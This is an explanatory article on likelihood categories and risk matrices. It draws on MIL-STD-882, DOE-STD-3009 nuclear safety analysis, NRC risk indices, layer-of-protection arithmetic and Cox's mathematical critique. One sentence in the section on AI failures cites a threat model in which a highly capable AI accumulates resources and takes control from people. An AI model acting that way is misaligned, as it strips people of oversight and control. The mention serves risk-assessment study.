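# Qualitative Likelihood Categories and Risk Matrices for Rating AI Failure Scenarios

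## What are likelihood categories and risk matrices?

A likelihood category is a named range of frequency or probability, such as "unlikely", that safety analysts use to rate how often an accident will happen. A risk matrix is a table that pairs likelihood categories with severity categories (named ranges of harm) and gives each pair a priority. Military engineers, chemical-plant operators and the US Department of Energy, which oversees nuclear sites, have used these tools for decades. More recently, AI developers, standards writers and researchers have applied them to failures of AI systems, including failures that nobody has yet seen. People disagree about whether the tools make judgments about such failures more rigorous or only make them look that way.

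### The basic terms

Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, traces the idea behind the matrix to Kaplan and Garrick, who in 1981 defined risk as the answers to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what is the outcome if it does?

A **failure scenario** describes what can go wrong as a chain of events by which a system causes harm. "Old wiring overheats at night and the kitchen burns before anyone wakes" is a failure scenario, but "fire" is too vague because a fire may hurt nobody or kill several people. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* uses fire to illustrate how hard it can be to choose which pair of likelihood and consequence to enter.

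"How likely" has two common meanings. **Frequency** is the expected number of occurrences per unit of exposure, usually per year. A "100-year flood" has a frequency of 0.01 per year, or an expected 10,000 floods in a million years, according to the US Geological Survey's explainer *100 year flood*. **Probability over a period** is the chance of at least one occurrence within a stated time. For a home in a 100-year flood zone, FloodSmart Canada's *1-in-100 Year Flood* gives a 26 percent chance of such a flood during a 30-year mortgage. If the years are independent, the chance of no flood in 30 years is 0.99 to the power of 30, or about 0.74, which leaves a 0.26 chance of at least one. The two measures differ more as the period grows. Over 200 years, the expected number of floods is two, but the probability of at least one is about 87 percent, since a probability cannot exceed 100 percent.

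**Severity** is the size of the harm if the scenario happens. PropertyCasualty360's *9 mistakes homeowners commonly make when filing an insurance claim* (2023) reports that the average US home-insurance payment between 2017 and 2021 was more than $83,500 for fire and lightning and $12,913 for wind and hail. **Expected loss** is frequency multiplied by severity. About 3 percent of insured households claimed for wind or hail; if that is a yearly rate, the expected loss is 0.03 × $12,913, or roughly $387 per household per year. Critics of risk matrices usually test a matrix's rankings against expected loss.

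An **order of magnitude** is a factor of ten, so a $300 bicycle and a $30,000 car differ in price by two orders of magnitude. An **ordinal scale** gives an order but no distances, like finishing places in a race. The second runner may have finished a fraction of a second behind the winner and the third a minute behind, and no arithmetic on their places can recover those gaps.

### A small matrix

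Suppose a householder deciding what to repair considers two failure scenarios, hail ruining the roof and the old wiring starting a fire. The householder draws up this table, with invented ranges.

| | Low severity (under $5,000) | Moderate severity ($5,000 to $50,000) | High severity (over $50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely (more than 1 in 10 per year) | Plan | Act now | Act now |
| Unlikely (1 in 100 to 1 in 10 per year) | Accept | Plan | Act now |
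| Rare (less than 1 in 100 per year) | Accept | Accept | Plan |

Hail damage has a 3 percent chance of happening each year and a loss of $12,913, so it is rated "unlikely" and "moderate", and its priority is "plan". Fires are less common than hail damage across all households, but this householder has seen the wiring and rates a fire "unlikely" rather than "rare". A fire would cause a loss above $50,000, which puts it in an "act now" cell. After an electrician replaces the wiring, the householder re-rates a fire as "rare", and its priority drops to "plan".

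The hail rating depends on how one reads PropertyCasualty360's report that around 3 percent of insureds had such a claim "from 2017-2021". This could mean 3 percent in each year or 3 percent over all five years. If it means the five-year total, the yearly rate is about 0.6 percent, hail becomes "rare", and the priority falls to "accept".

The householder decided which cells should read "act now" by choosing which losses to avoid, not by consulting insurance records. Wall argues that this choice belongs in the definition of risk as a fourth question: how does the decision maker feel about the outcomes? He even calls a matrix's colours and scores meaningless if the decision maker did not determine them.

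### Words, ranges and scores

The tool owes much to US military system-safety standards. The Department of Defense issued the first, MIL-STD-882, in July 1969. The 1977 revision, MIL-STD-882A, introduced hazard probability and added frequency categories to the existing severity categories (Smith, 2008, *Update on Revisions to MIL-STD-882*). Later editions appeared in 1984, 1993, 2000 and 2012. The 2012 edition, MIL-STD-882E, was amended in September 2023. According to slides from the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), a working group will recommend whether to revise, cancel or partly replace the standard. A safety supplement from the Department of the Air Force (2026) still refers to it.

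Three kinds of likelihood scale appear in and around these standards, and they differ in how much a rating commits the analyst to.

The Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977) gave six likelihood levels short descriptions but no numbers: "frequent", "reasonably probable", "occasional", "remote", "extremely improbable" and "impossible". A "remote" hazard was so unlikely that one could assume it would not happen to a given item. By 2012 the Department had given nearly the same description to "improbable", while "remote" had come to mean unlikely but possible in the life of an item.

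An optional appendix to the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) gives example numerical ranges for the standard's verbal likelihood levels.

| Level | Description for one item | Example probability |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Likely to occur often in its life | 1 in 10 or more |
| Probable | Will occur several times in its life | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| Occasional | Likely to occur sometime in its life | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
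| Remote | Unlikely, but possible in its life | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 |
| Improbable | So unlikely that one can assume it may not occur in its life | Less than 1 in a million |

The ranges need a unit of exposure, such as a flight hour, a missile firing, a year of service or the life of one item. An event that "will occur several times" in an item's life cannot have a probability below 1 in 10 over that life, so the numbers fit the words only if the unit is much shorter than the item's life. The Department requires each program to document the numerical definitions it uses.

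The steps are also uneven, since "probable" and "occasional" each span one order of magnitude and "remote" spans three. According to NDIA conference slides on the 2000 edition, which used the same boundaries, a committee set them and had too few levels to limit each step to a factor of ten. The limit of one in a million came from the munitions field, where it "seemed 'unapproachable'".

An engineer can use such a table to find the category for a calculated probability. Another NDIA presentation uses a fault tree (a diagram that combines the probabilities of contributing failures) to calculate the probability that a gun fires inadvertently. The result is 1.08 × 10⁻⁴, or about 1 in 9,300, which the engineer records as "remote". The engineer would also have recorded 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 500,000 as "remote".

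The 2012 standard's matrix combines these likelihood levels with four severity categories, which are divided at monetary losses of $100,000, $1 million and $10 million. A mishap that causes death is "catastrophic" regardless of the monetary loss. A catastrophic mishap is a "serious" risk, the second-highest of four risk levels, if its likelihood is "remote", and a "medium" risk if its likelihood is "improbable".

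**Scores.** The analyst replaces each category with a number, say from 1 to 5, and combines the numbers. The Department gave this method as an example in 1977. Multiplication is the most common rule, according to Wall. In the householder's table, with rows and columns numbered 1 to 3, hail would score 2 × 2 = 4 and the fire 2 × 3 = 6. After the rewiring, the fire would score 1 × 3 = 3, below hail, although the table in words gives both the same priority.

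Wall reproduces a US Army matrix that scores likelihood from 1 ("almost never") to 5 ("almost certain") and consequence from 1 ("negligible") to 4 ("catastrophic"), with weights of 0.4 for likelihood and 0.6 for consequence. His formula multiplies the weighted scores, but the figures in the Army's cells are weighted sums. For example, a "highly likely" and "catastrophic" event scores 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.0. Adding and multiplying can rank events differently. An almost certain negligible event ranks below an almost-never catastrophic one under the weighted sum (2.6 versus 2.8) but above it under plain multiplication (5 versus 4).

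### Failures without records

MIL-STD-882E does not require numbers. The Department of Defense calls representative frequency data "generally preferable" to qualitative analysis, but it calls reliance on the verbal descriptions "necessary and appropriate" when such data are absent. Wall reports that users of risk matrices often defend them in a similar way, saying that quantitative information is "scarce or nonexistent".

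Missing data can mean different things, though. In 1977 the Department of Defense expected that engineers would seldom have a numerical probability early in a design, and suggested that they derive a qualitative one from research and the historical safety data of similar systems. For a new aircraft's hydraulic pump, for example, engineers can use the failure records of older pumps. The USGS's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* explains that hydrologists also base flood estimates on a record, using all the annual peak flows measured at a streamgage. The categories were developed for equipment like the pump, where even a verbal rating usually drew on some relevant history.

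Risk matrices were already hard to apply to software. The Department of Defense standard MIL-STD-882E states that the failure probability of a single software function "cannot be based on historical data". For the initial assessment of software, it therefore replaces likelihood in the table with the degree of control the software has over hardware. The resulting cell indicates how much analysis and testing to do, and the standard explicitly states that it is not an assessment of risk.

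Many AI failure scenarios are even less like the hydraulic pump. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed ten techniques from other industries for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people on a wide variety of cognitive tasks. They strongly recommended risk matrices for comparing risks and setting priorities, but warned that the techniques they reviewed would not suffice for catastrophic risks from AI. They describe one scenario in which a highly capable system accumulates resources and eventually takes control from people. Analysts have no fleet of earlier systems in which to count how often that has happened.

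One reason supporters give for using the categories anyway is the hope that they will make ratings more consistent. If teams share definitions, a manager can compare their ratings. The Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000) described its approach as a consistent means of evaluating mishap risks, and the 2012 revision aimed to make practice more consistent across programs. Supporters also hope that written ratings will make the reasoning easier to challenge, especially if the reasons are recorded too. The 1977 standard required contractors to document their rationale for each hazard probability. The Ministry of Defence considers the matrix too broad-brush to be the only technique used for complex or high-consequence issues, but useful for identifying issues that need closer study.

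Critics fear that shared words hide disagreement. Two reviewers can agree on "unlikely" when one means 1 in 20 and the other means 1 in 10,000, and Wall cites research in which people attached very different meanings to such words. Critics also fear false precision, meaning ratings that are finer than the evidence supports. Two of the red cells in the Army's matrix have scores of 3.8 and 4.0, and Wall notes that nobody explains the coding behind them. An expert who only guessed at the likelihood and the consequence would get equally precise scores.

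## How do nuclear and process-safety analysts decide that an accident is "unlikely"?

At a nuclear laboratory or a chemical plant, "unlikely" usually stands for the result of a rough calculation. An analyst estimates how often something starts to go wrong, multiplies that by the chance that each safeguard fails, and looks up the result in a table that assigns a category to each range of annual frequencies. The Department of Energy's *Preparation of Nonreactor Nuclear Facility Documented Safety Analysis* (DOE-STD-3009, 2014) describes one version of this procedure for nuclear facilities other than reactors, such as waste stores and processing plants.

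### The Department of Energy's four categories

Under the 2014 edition, analysts must place each accident in one of four likelihood categories.

| Category | Likelihood per year | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated | More than 1 in 100 | May occur several times in the facility's lifetime |
| Unlikely | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 | Not anticipated to occur in the facility's lifetime |
| Extremely unlikely | 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 | Will probably not occur in the facility's lifetime |
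| Beyond extremely unlikely | Less than 1 in a million | All other accidents |

The descriptions match the frequency ranges only loosely. Over a facility's 40-year lifetime, an accident with a frequency just above 1 in 100 per year would be expected to occur about 0.4 times, well short of "several". The chance of at least one occurrence in that time is about 33 percent at the top of the "unlikely" range and 0.4 percent at the bottom. "Will probably not occur" therefore describes accidents with a lifetime chance of 0.4 percent or less, although it sounds weaker than "not anticipated to occur", the description of "unlikely" accidents. The Department also lists the 100-year flood as "unlikely", although its frequency of 1 in 100 per year is exactly on the boundary with "anticipated". Analysts could easily choose different categories depending on whether they had only the descriptions or only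 the numbers.

The 1994 edition left more to the analyst. It based the ranking of consequences and frequencies on the "judgment of the analysts", as quoted in Mahn and Walker's *A DOE-STD-3009 Hazard and Accident Analysis Methodology for Non-reactor Nuclear Facilities*. Its severity table used phrases such as "considerable onsite impact". It also suggested that a likelihood category typically span two orders of magnitude, as the middle two categories above do. Accidents expected once in 150 years and once in 9,000 years can therefore get the same rating, a problem critics call range compression.

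Mahn and Walker, of Sandia National Laboratories, used the same boundaries but different labels. They called accidents between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 "very unlikely" and anything rarer "extremely unlikely". So an accident they rated "extremely unlikely" was always less frequent than one given the same rating under the 2014 edition.

In 2014 the Department of Energy replaced the severity phrases with radiation doses and chemical concentrations, at least for the public and for workers in neighbouring buildings. It also made its ranges compulsory for anyone who combines likelihood and severity into a risk ranking. The ranking itself is optional, as the Department's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for DOE-STD-3009-2014* confirmed in a June 2026 update. The Department's *DOE-STD-3009-94 Chg Notice 3* (2026) lists the older edition as superseded, but according to the FAQs many existing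 facilities still use it, and senior officials can approve it for smaller modifications.

### One fire, from hazard to rating

Mahn and Walker give enough data to follow one example, a fire at Sandia, through the whole process. A test unit contains some combustible material and 50 curies of plutonium-239 (the curie is a unit of radioactivity). The unit catches fire while being irradiated in a shielded cell. A heat sensor should trigger a relay that turns off the cell's ventilation. If the ventilation keeps running, it may carry plutonium up the exhaust stack and off the site.

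The analyst begins with **hazard identification**, which means recording the type, quantity, form and location of the hazardous material and the energy sources that could disperse it. The Department requires analysts to record the largest quantity the facility stores or uses, so for this scenario the analyst enters all 50 curies.

The analyst next assigns an **unmitigated rating**, which treats the safeguards under review as absent. Under the 2014 rules, the unmitigated likelihood is generally the likelihood of the initiating event, the first event in the sequence. The analyst may not count on fire suppression, ventilation filters or an operator stepping in. A passive feature, such as a container strong enough to stay closed when dropped, can count if an assessment shows that it would survive the accident.

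Sandia ran 12 of these tests a year, each lasting eight hours, and Mahn and Walker list three ways for the fire to start:

- Someone makes an error that causes an unexpected chemical reaction. At 1 in 1,000 per test, this gives 0.012 fires per year.
- A barrier between reactive chemicals fails, at 0.001 per year.
- Electrical equipment in the test unit short-circuits. At one in a million per hour over 96 hours, this gives about 0.0001 per year.

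Together these come to about 0.013 fires per year, or one in 76 years, which makes the unmitigated fire "anticipated". The Department also tells analysts to assume generally that an accident caused by human error is "anticipated" unless they can justify a lower rating.

To rate **severity**, Mahn and Walker looked up the dose from one curie released through the stack. At 3,000 metres it was 0.7 rem, so 50 curies would give 35 rem. (The rem is a unit of radiation dose, and people in the United States receive about 0.36 rem a year from natural background.) In the 2014 edition, a dose to the public is "high" from 25 rem, "moderate" from 5 rem and "low" below that, so this fire is "high". Under Sandia's criteria the same dose was "low", because those criteria were based on immediate health effects and Mahn and Walker expected no permanent ones.

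The dose also depends on how much plutonium the fire releases. The Department's usual formula multiplies five factors: the material at risk, the fraction the accident affects, the fraction that becomes airborne, the fraction fine enough to breathe in, and the fraction that escapes the building. Mahn and Walker assumed that all 50 curies went up the stack. If a tenth of the plutonium went up the stack in breathable form, the dose would be 3.5 rem and the severity "low". The Department allows smaller fractions only with a technical basis, and the unmitigated calculation must assume everything airborne escapes the building.

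The analyst can now find the **risk class** in the Department's example matrix.

| Severity | Beyond extremely unlikely | Extremely unlikely | Unlikely | Anticipated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | III | II | I | I |
| Moderate | IV | III | II | II |
| Low | IV | IV | III | III |

Class I means a situation of major concern, class II of concern, class III of minor concern and class IV of minimal concern. The unmitigated fire is in class I. The Department warns that the exercise is meant "to gain perspective, not to quantify residual risk against formal criteria", so a class IV rating does not by itself make a risk acceptable. According to the FAQs, unmitigated risk estimates under DOE-STD-1120, the Department's standard for closing and dismantling facilities, are one more input when analysts and the Department discuss which controls to select.

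The fire then needs controls. The Department prefers first to reduce the amount of hazardous material. Cutting the plutonium to 35 curies would lower the dose to 24.5 rem, and cutting it to 7 curies would lower the dose to 4.9 rem. After that, the Department prefers engineered controls to administrative ones (rules and procedures), passive controls to active ones, and controls that prevent a release to those that reduce its effects. An analyst may depart from this order but has to give a technical reason.

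Finally, the analyst makes a **mitigated rating** with the controls in place. The table below starts with the fire without any controls, then credits them one at a time. Mahn and Walker give the automatic shutdown's failure probabilities as 5 in 100 for the heat sensor channel and 1 in 10,000 for the relay. The last two rows add a hypothetical second sensor that fails independently of the first and a hypothetical filter that stops 99.9 percent of the plutonium, an efficiency used in an example in the FAQs.

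| Controls credited | Releases per year | Dose off site | Rating | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.013 | 35 rem | Anticipated, high | I |
| Automatic shutdown | 0.0007 | 35 rem | Unlikely, high | I |
| Shutdown with a second sensor | 0.00003 | 35 rem | Extremely unlikely, high | II |
| Second sensor and filter | 0.00003 | 0.035 rem | Extremely unlikely, low | IV |

The automatic shutdown makes a release about 20 times rarer but does not change the risk class. Mahn and Walker included the sensor failure in their "unmitigated" frequency, so they rated the fire "unlikely" from the start. Anyone comparing ratings from two facilities would need to know which safeguards each analyst had counted.

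### What the likelihood category does not decide

For the most serious accidents, the Department mostly chooses controls based on dose rather than the risk-class table. If the unmitigated dose to a member of the public would exceed 25 rem, a fixed value called the Evaluation Guideline, the facility must have safety-class controls, the most stringent kind, which protect the public. This requirement applies whether the analyst has rated the accident "anticipated", "unlikely" or "extremely unlikely".

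The fire's unmitigated dose is 35 rem whichever controls the analyst credits, so the fire needs safety-class controls in every row of the table above. In the last row, the filter would be one of these controls. Adding the second sensor improves the risk class from I to II, but the analyst still has to show that other controls bring the dose below 25 rem, unless the preventive controls eliminate the hazard or stop the accident before a release.

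The older approach also used the Evaluation Guideline. In a revision of the 1994 edition, the Department of Energy (2006) defined safety-class equipment by comparison with this guideline. It also said that the edition's guidance on hazard analysis was not based on probabilistic risk assessment (a full numerical model of a facility's accidents). The 2014 edition does not require such an assessment either.

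The Department calls the 25 rem guideline a planning tool and does not consider 25 rem an acceptable dose. It says the guideline is valuable mainly because a numerical benchmark makes decisions more uniform than they could otherwise be. The FAQs call the guideline a "bright line". For doses between 5 and 25 rem, analysts should consider safety-class controls and explain their decision, partly because the dose calculation is uncertain.

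Giving dose more weight than frequency is sensible because an inspector can check how much plutonium a room contains, and physics constrains how far it can spread. The frequency of an accident that the facility has never had is harder to check. But the dose calculation also contains assumptions, such as the fraction of plutonium the fire releases, so the Department requires the calculation to be conservative overall.

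Likelihood still affects some decisions. If safety-class controls would be too costly or impractical, the operator may use a full probabilistic risk assessment to argue about whether they are needed. An existing facility that cannot reduce the dose from an accident below 25 rem has to report the accident's likelihood and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. The June 2026 FAQs also cover workers 100 metres from a release, for whom the next tier of controls becomes compulsory at 100 rem. When the dose approaches that threshold, the Department recommends a further evaluation that considers probability and uncertainty as well as dose.

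### What "beyond extremely unlikely" allows an analyst to omit

Mahn and Walker used the lowest category for accidents that nobody needs to analyse. Their paper partly aimed to defend the frequencies that let analysts exclude "incredible" events, those below one in a million per year, from the set of accidents that a facility must be designed to withstand.

The 2014 edition lets analysts use a frequency cutoff only for man-made events from outside the facility, such as an aircraft crash. If a conservative calculation puts the frequency of a crash below one in a million per year, the safety analysis need not evaluate it further. Analysts may not use this cutoff to dismiss accidents in the facility's own operations. The Department's example is a "red oil" explosion, which can happen when solvent and nitric acid react in nuclear fuel processing. The Department says the rule is meant to make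 analysts evaluate the hazard objectively and look for controls. Another reason may be that analysts can estimate crash rates from aviation records, but often get a very low frequency for an internal accident by multiplying assumptions about the facility's own equipment.

To exclude an operational accident, the analyst has to argue in one of two ways that it is implausible. Neither involves a number. The first is to show that the accident would take many unlikely human actions that nobody would have a reason to perform, considering motives short of intent to cause harm. Such a sequence must also never have happened at any nonreactor nuclear facility. The second is to argue convincingly that physical laws rule the accident out, without relying on the facility's safety features.

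Analysts can still use a full probabilistic risk assessment to classify an operational accident as "beyond design basis". They then study it in less detail, using realistic rather than conservative assumptions, and look for a "cliff edge", meaning an accident with far larger consequences than any in the main analysis. In the example risk matrix, an accident with "high" consequences is class III, one step above minimal concern, even in the lowest likelihood category.

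### Where the numbers come from

Mahn and Walker used numbers because reviewers challenged purely verbal ratings. Reviewers asked to see the calculations behind a category, questioned the assumptions, and sometimes did not accept "engineering judgment" as a reason. They were especially likely to dispute ratings of "incredible". The paper's solution was to use generic failure data, which are published failure rates for a type of equipment or human action in general, not for one particular facility.

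The analysts drew on three compilations from the 1990s, produced by Sandia, the Department of Energy and the Savannah River nuclear site. These list failure rates for items such as ventilation equipment and electrical systems, and probabilities of human error. The figures represent typical US facilities with standard designs, commercial equipment and knowledgeable staff. An analyst still has to judge whether a given facility is typical and estimate a figure for any step the compilations omit.

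A single generic figure can change an accident's rating. In another of Mahn and Walker's examples, workers move 35 casks a year by forklift. Each move has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a driving accident, and the cask lid then fails structurally in 5 of 100 cases. The resulting frequency is about 0.002 per year, which is rated "unlikely". In the worst version, workers also fail to leave an extremely high radiation field. The paper gives this human error a probability of 1 in 1,000, which lowers the frequency to about two in a million per year and the rating to "very unlikely".

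Different sources of numbers can also lead to different ratings for the same accident. For analysts who want some numerical basis, the 2014 edition suggests a probability of 0.1 for a human error and 0.01 for an independent equipment failure. For the test-cell fire, applying 0.1 to each of the 12 tests would give 1.2 fires a year, and a sensor that fails 1 time in 100 would reduce that to 0.012 releases a year, which is "anticipated". The generic data gave 0.0006 releases a year for the same sequence, which is "unlikely". A laboratory with a few years of test records would see that 1.2 fires a year was far too high, and the Department also accepts historical data as a basis for the rating.

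The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Use of Appendix A Risk Index Methodology* describes a more structured version for the nuclear fuel facilities that the Commission licenses. The analyst gives each event an index, which is roughly the power of ten in its frequency or probability, so 1 in 100 becomes −2. Unlike scores from an ordinal scale, these indices can meaningfully be added, because adding them is equivalent to multiplying the frequencies and probabilities. A total of −4 or lower counts as "unlikely", and −5 or lower as "highly unlikely".

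The Commission defines these terms more strictly than the Department of Energy does. Its "unlikely" covers 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 per year, the range just below the Department's "unlikely". The Department would rate the test-cell release, at about 0.0007 per year with the automatic shutdown, as "unlikely", while the Commission would rate it as "not unlikely". The Commission's categories also play a larger role in regulation, because operators can use the index to show that they meet the Commission's performance requirements.

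Most of the Commission's guidance is about distinguishing frequency from probability. A pump failure has a frequency, such as once in ten years, while a shutoff valve that operates only in an emergency has a probability of failure on demand. Suppose an operator must sample a solution before each transfer and fails to do so 1 time in 100. The index for one transfer is −2. With 10 transfers a year, the mistake happens 0.1 times a year, for an index of −1. With 100 transfers, it happens once a year, for an index of 0, and an analyst who forgot to count the transfers would make the accident look 100 times rarer than it is.

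For a sequence of two continuous failures, analysts also multiply by how long the first lasts, because the second has to happen before anyone repairs the first. If each occurs once in 100 years and the first lasts about a tenth of a year, the combined frequency is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000 per year. Without the duration, the result would be in the wrong units.

The Commission wants indices to be based on operating evidence where it is available, and warns that evidence can rarely justify an index of −4 or −5 for a single safeguard. It treats the category boundaries as approximate.

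### Layers of protection

Process-safety engineers at chemical plants use much the same arithmetic in **layer of protection analysis**. They start with the frequency of an initiating event and multiply it by each independent protection layer's probability of failure on demand. A layer is independent if neither the initiating event nor the failure of another layer can disable it. The engineers compare the result with the company's target frequency for accidents of that severity. If the result is too high, they add a layer or improve an existing one.

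Take a tank of flammable liquid that can overflow when its level controller fails. The numbers here are invented.

| Event | Frequency or probability | Accident frequency so far, per year |
|---|---|---|
| The level controller fails | 0.1 per year | 0.1 |
| The operator does not respond to the high-level alarm | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| The automatic shutoff fails | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| The wall around the tank does not contain the spill | 0.01 | 0.000001 |

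If the company's target is 1 in 100,000 per year, the alarm and the shutoff are not enough, because they leave a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year, ten times the target. With the wall, the frequency is 1 in 1,000,000 per year, a tenth of the target, and the design passes.

Suppose that the controller, the alarm and the shutoff all take their readings from the same level gauge. If the gauge sticks at "half full", the controller keeps filling the tank, the alarm stays silent and the shutoff does not close, which leaves only the wall to contain the spill. If a stuck gauge causes every controller failure, the frequency of an uncontained spill is 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000 per year. That is a thousand times the calculated figure, even if every number in the table is correct for its own row. If the gauge causes only one controller failure in ten, the frequency is about 1 in 10,000 per year, and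 the design still misses its target by a factor of ten.

The Department of Energy's simple rule guards against this by assigning a probability of 1 to events that are not independent. In the tank example, an analyst would give no credit to an alarm or shutoff that the stuck gauge had already disabled. Similarly, the Department sets the unmitigated likelihood of an earthquake-caused fire equal to the likelihood of the earthquake, with no reduction for the chance that the earthquake starts no fire.

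Mahn and Walker assumed independence in both of their examples and told analysts to check whether the assumption was valid. It may not hold in the cask example, where they multiplied the chance of a forklift crash by the chance that workers fail to evacuate. A crash that breaks open a cask could also injure the driver or block the way out, and then the 1 in 1,000 estimate for failing to evacuate would be much too low.

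Shared causes can also be organisational. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission notes that even a very reliable passive control can be defeated if the operator tracks plant changes poorly. It therefore allows a safeguard an index below −1 only if high-quality management supports it. The same management usually looks after all the layers, so neglect could weaken several at once.

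## What do risk matrices get wrong mathematically?

A risk matrix can rank accidents in the wrong order even when the analyst knows the exact frequency and severity of each one, because it sorts them into a few rectangular cells and discards the exact values. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, worked out the conditions a matrix must meet to avoid the worst of these errors, and found that very few ways of colouring the cells meet them.

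### Cox's rules for colouring a matrix

Cox tests a matrix against expected loss. In the simplest version, probability and severity both run from 0 to 1. Red cells have the highest priority and green cells the lowest. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a blog post for project managers, explains his three rules:

- **Weak consistency:** every risk in a red cell has a higher expected loss than every risk in a green cell.
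- **Betweenness:** a small increase in probability and severity cannot move a risk straight from green to red. Any upward-sloping line from a green cell to a red one has to pass through a cell of another colour.
- **Consistent colouring:** risks with the same expected loss have the same colour, as far as possible.

No matrix can satisfy the third rule completely. A curve through all the points with an expected loss of 0.2 slopes downwards, because severity must fall as probability rises. The edges of the cells are horizontal and vertical, so they can't follow the curve. Cox therefore applies the rule strictly only to red and green, and lets the intermediate colour cover a mixture of risk levels.

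He then proves two lemmas from weak consistency. The first is that a red cell cannot share an edge with a green cell. Suppose the two cells lie side by side. Take a green point near the top of the shared edge and a red point near the bottom, both so close to the edge that their severities are practically equal. The green point has the higher probability and therefore the higher expected loss, which violates weak consistency. The same argument works for cells that lie one above the other.

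The other lemma is that no red cell can be in the bottom row or the left column. The bottom row includes probabilities down to zero, so every cell in it contains risks with almost no expected loss. For example, a risk with a probability of 0.001 and a severity of 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.0009, far less than a risk in the green corner cell with a probability and severity of 0.3, which has an expected loss of 0.09. The left column has the same problem with severities near zero.

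A consistent matrix therefore needs at least three colours. By Cox's theorem, a matrix that follows all three rules must also have a green left column and bottom row, and no red in the second column or second row. This leaves only one three-colour scheme for a three-by-three matrix.

| | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High probability | Green | Yellow | Red |
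| Medium probability | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Low probability | Green | Green | Green |

A four-by-four matrix also has only one permitted color scheme, with four red cells in the top right corner. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) reports that a five-by-five matrix has two.

Few safety engineers would want to use the scheme in the table, because if each category covers a third of the scale, a 30 percent chance of the worst possible outcome is green. This rating is logically consistent, since the expected loss of 0.3 is less than the 0.44 of the mildest red risk, but it shows that equal steps are a poor choice for rare disasters. Engineers usually prefer logarithmic scales, in which each category spans a factor of ten or more. Cox's colouring theorem does not transfer directly to those scales. *Visualising content and context using issue maps* (2009),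 another post on the same blog, points out that the theorem rests on tacit assumptions as well as the three rules. The two lemmas do transfer, because neither argument depends on the size of the steps.

A logarithmic matrix can satisfy weak consistency, the most important rule. The householder's table from the first section does, since every "act now" cell has an expected loss of at least $500 a year and every "accept" cell has at most $500. It fails betweenness, though, because a 9.9 percent chance of losing $4,900 is "accept" while a 10.1 percent chance of losing $5,100 is "act now". The Department of Energy's example matrix passes both tests if radiation dose measures the harm. The mildest class I risk is 25 rem at 1 in 10,000 per year, an expected dose of 0.0025 rem per year, and the worst class IV risk has an expected dose of 0.0005 rem per year.

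Good colouring therefore prevents confusion between the top and bottom priorities. It does not help rank two risks of the same colour, and a yellow risk can still be larger than a red one.

### How many comparisons come out right?

Cox claims that typical matrices can "correctly and unambiguously" compare only a small fraction of randomly selected pairs of hazards, for example less than 10 percent. The permitted three-by-three matrix shows why the fraction is small. Suppose probability and severity are independent and each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. A random hazard then has a 1 in 9 chance of being red and a 5 in 9 chance of being green. The colours guarantee the right order only if one hazard is red and the other green, which has a probability of 2 × 1/9 × 5/9, or about 12 percent.

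In all the other pairs, either the two hazards have the same colour or only one is yellow. If they have the same colour, the matrix ranks them no better than chance. If only one is yellow, the colours often give the right order, but the user cannot tell when they do not.

The exact percentage depends on the matrix and the hazards. The permitted four-by-four scheme has four red cells and seven green ones, which raises the guaranteed share to about 22 percent. If an organisation's hazards were all either frequent and severe or rare and minor, the colours would separate them well, but the organisation would have little need for a matrix to do that.

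Among real hazards, more severe accidents are often less frequent. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* (Rozell, 2015) calls this negative correlation common in terrorism assessments. Safety work also tends to produce it, since engineers try hardest to eliminate accidents that are both frequent and severe.

Cox warns that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when hazards with higher probability tend to have lower severity. Take a two-by-two matrix with both scales running from 0 to 1 and divided at 0.5. A hazard is red if its probability and severity are both above 0.5, green if both are below, and yellow otherwise. Suppose that every hazard's probability and severity add up to 0.8. If risk is probability times severity, every green hazard has a risk above 0.15 and every yellow hazard has a risk of 0.15 or less, so the matrix rates the smaller risks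 as more serious.

| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Colour | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.4 | Green | 0.16 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.1 | Yellow | 0.07 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.7 | Yellow | 0.07 |

Hazard A has the lowest priority but the largest expected loss. All the green hazards have an expected loss above 0.15 and all the yellow ones are below it, so whenever two hazards have different colours, the matrix ranks them in the wrong order. For these pairs it does worse than random ranking, which would be right half the time.

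Negative correlation does not always have this effect. If probability and severity added up to 1.2 instead, hazards near the middle would be red, and the same matrix would rank hazards correctly whenever their colours differed. The effect depends on where the hazards lie relative to the dividing lines. Rozell thinks analysts of security threats are unlikely to know how probability and consequence are correlated, so they cannot tell whether their matrix helps or misleads them.

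### Range compression

The Department of Energy's "unlikely" category includes both an accident with a frequency of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per year and one that is 90 times as frequent, at 9.9 × 10⁻³ per year. An accident at 9 × 10⁻⁵ per year falls in a different category, "extremely unlikely", although it is almost as frequent as the first accident.

Range compression matters most when analysts want to measure improvement. Pickering, in *Risk matrices*, says analysts commonly rate a risk again after adding a control, to show that the control works. A control that cut an accident's frequency from 9 × 10⁻³ to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per year would make it 45 times rarer without changing its category. A control that cut the frequency from 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻⁵ would achieve very little but would earn a better rating.

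Cox argues that organisations cannot allocate resources effectively using a risk matrix's categories. According to Wall, a manager choosing between safety measures needs to know how much each one reduces the risk and what it costs. A matrix doesn't include costs, and its categories are often too wide to show the reduction in risk.

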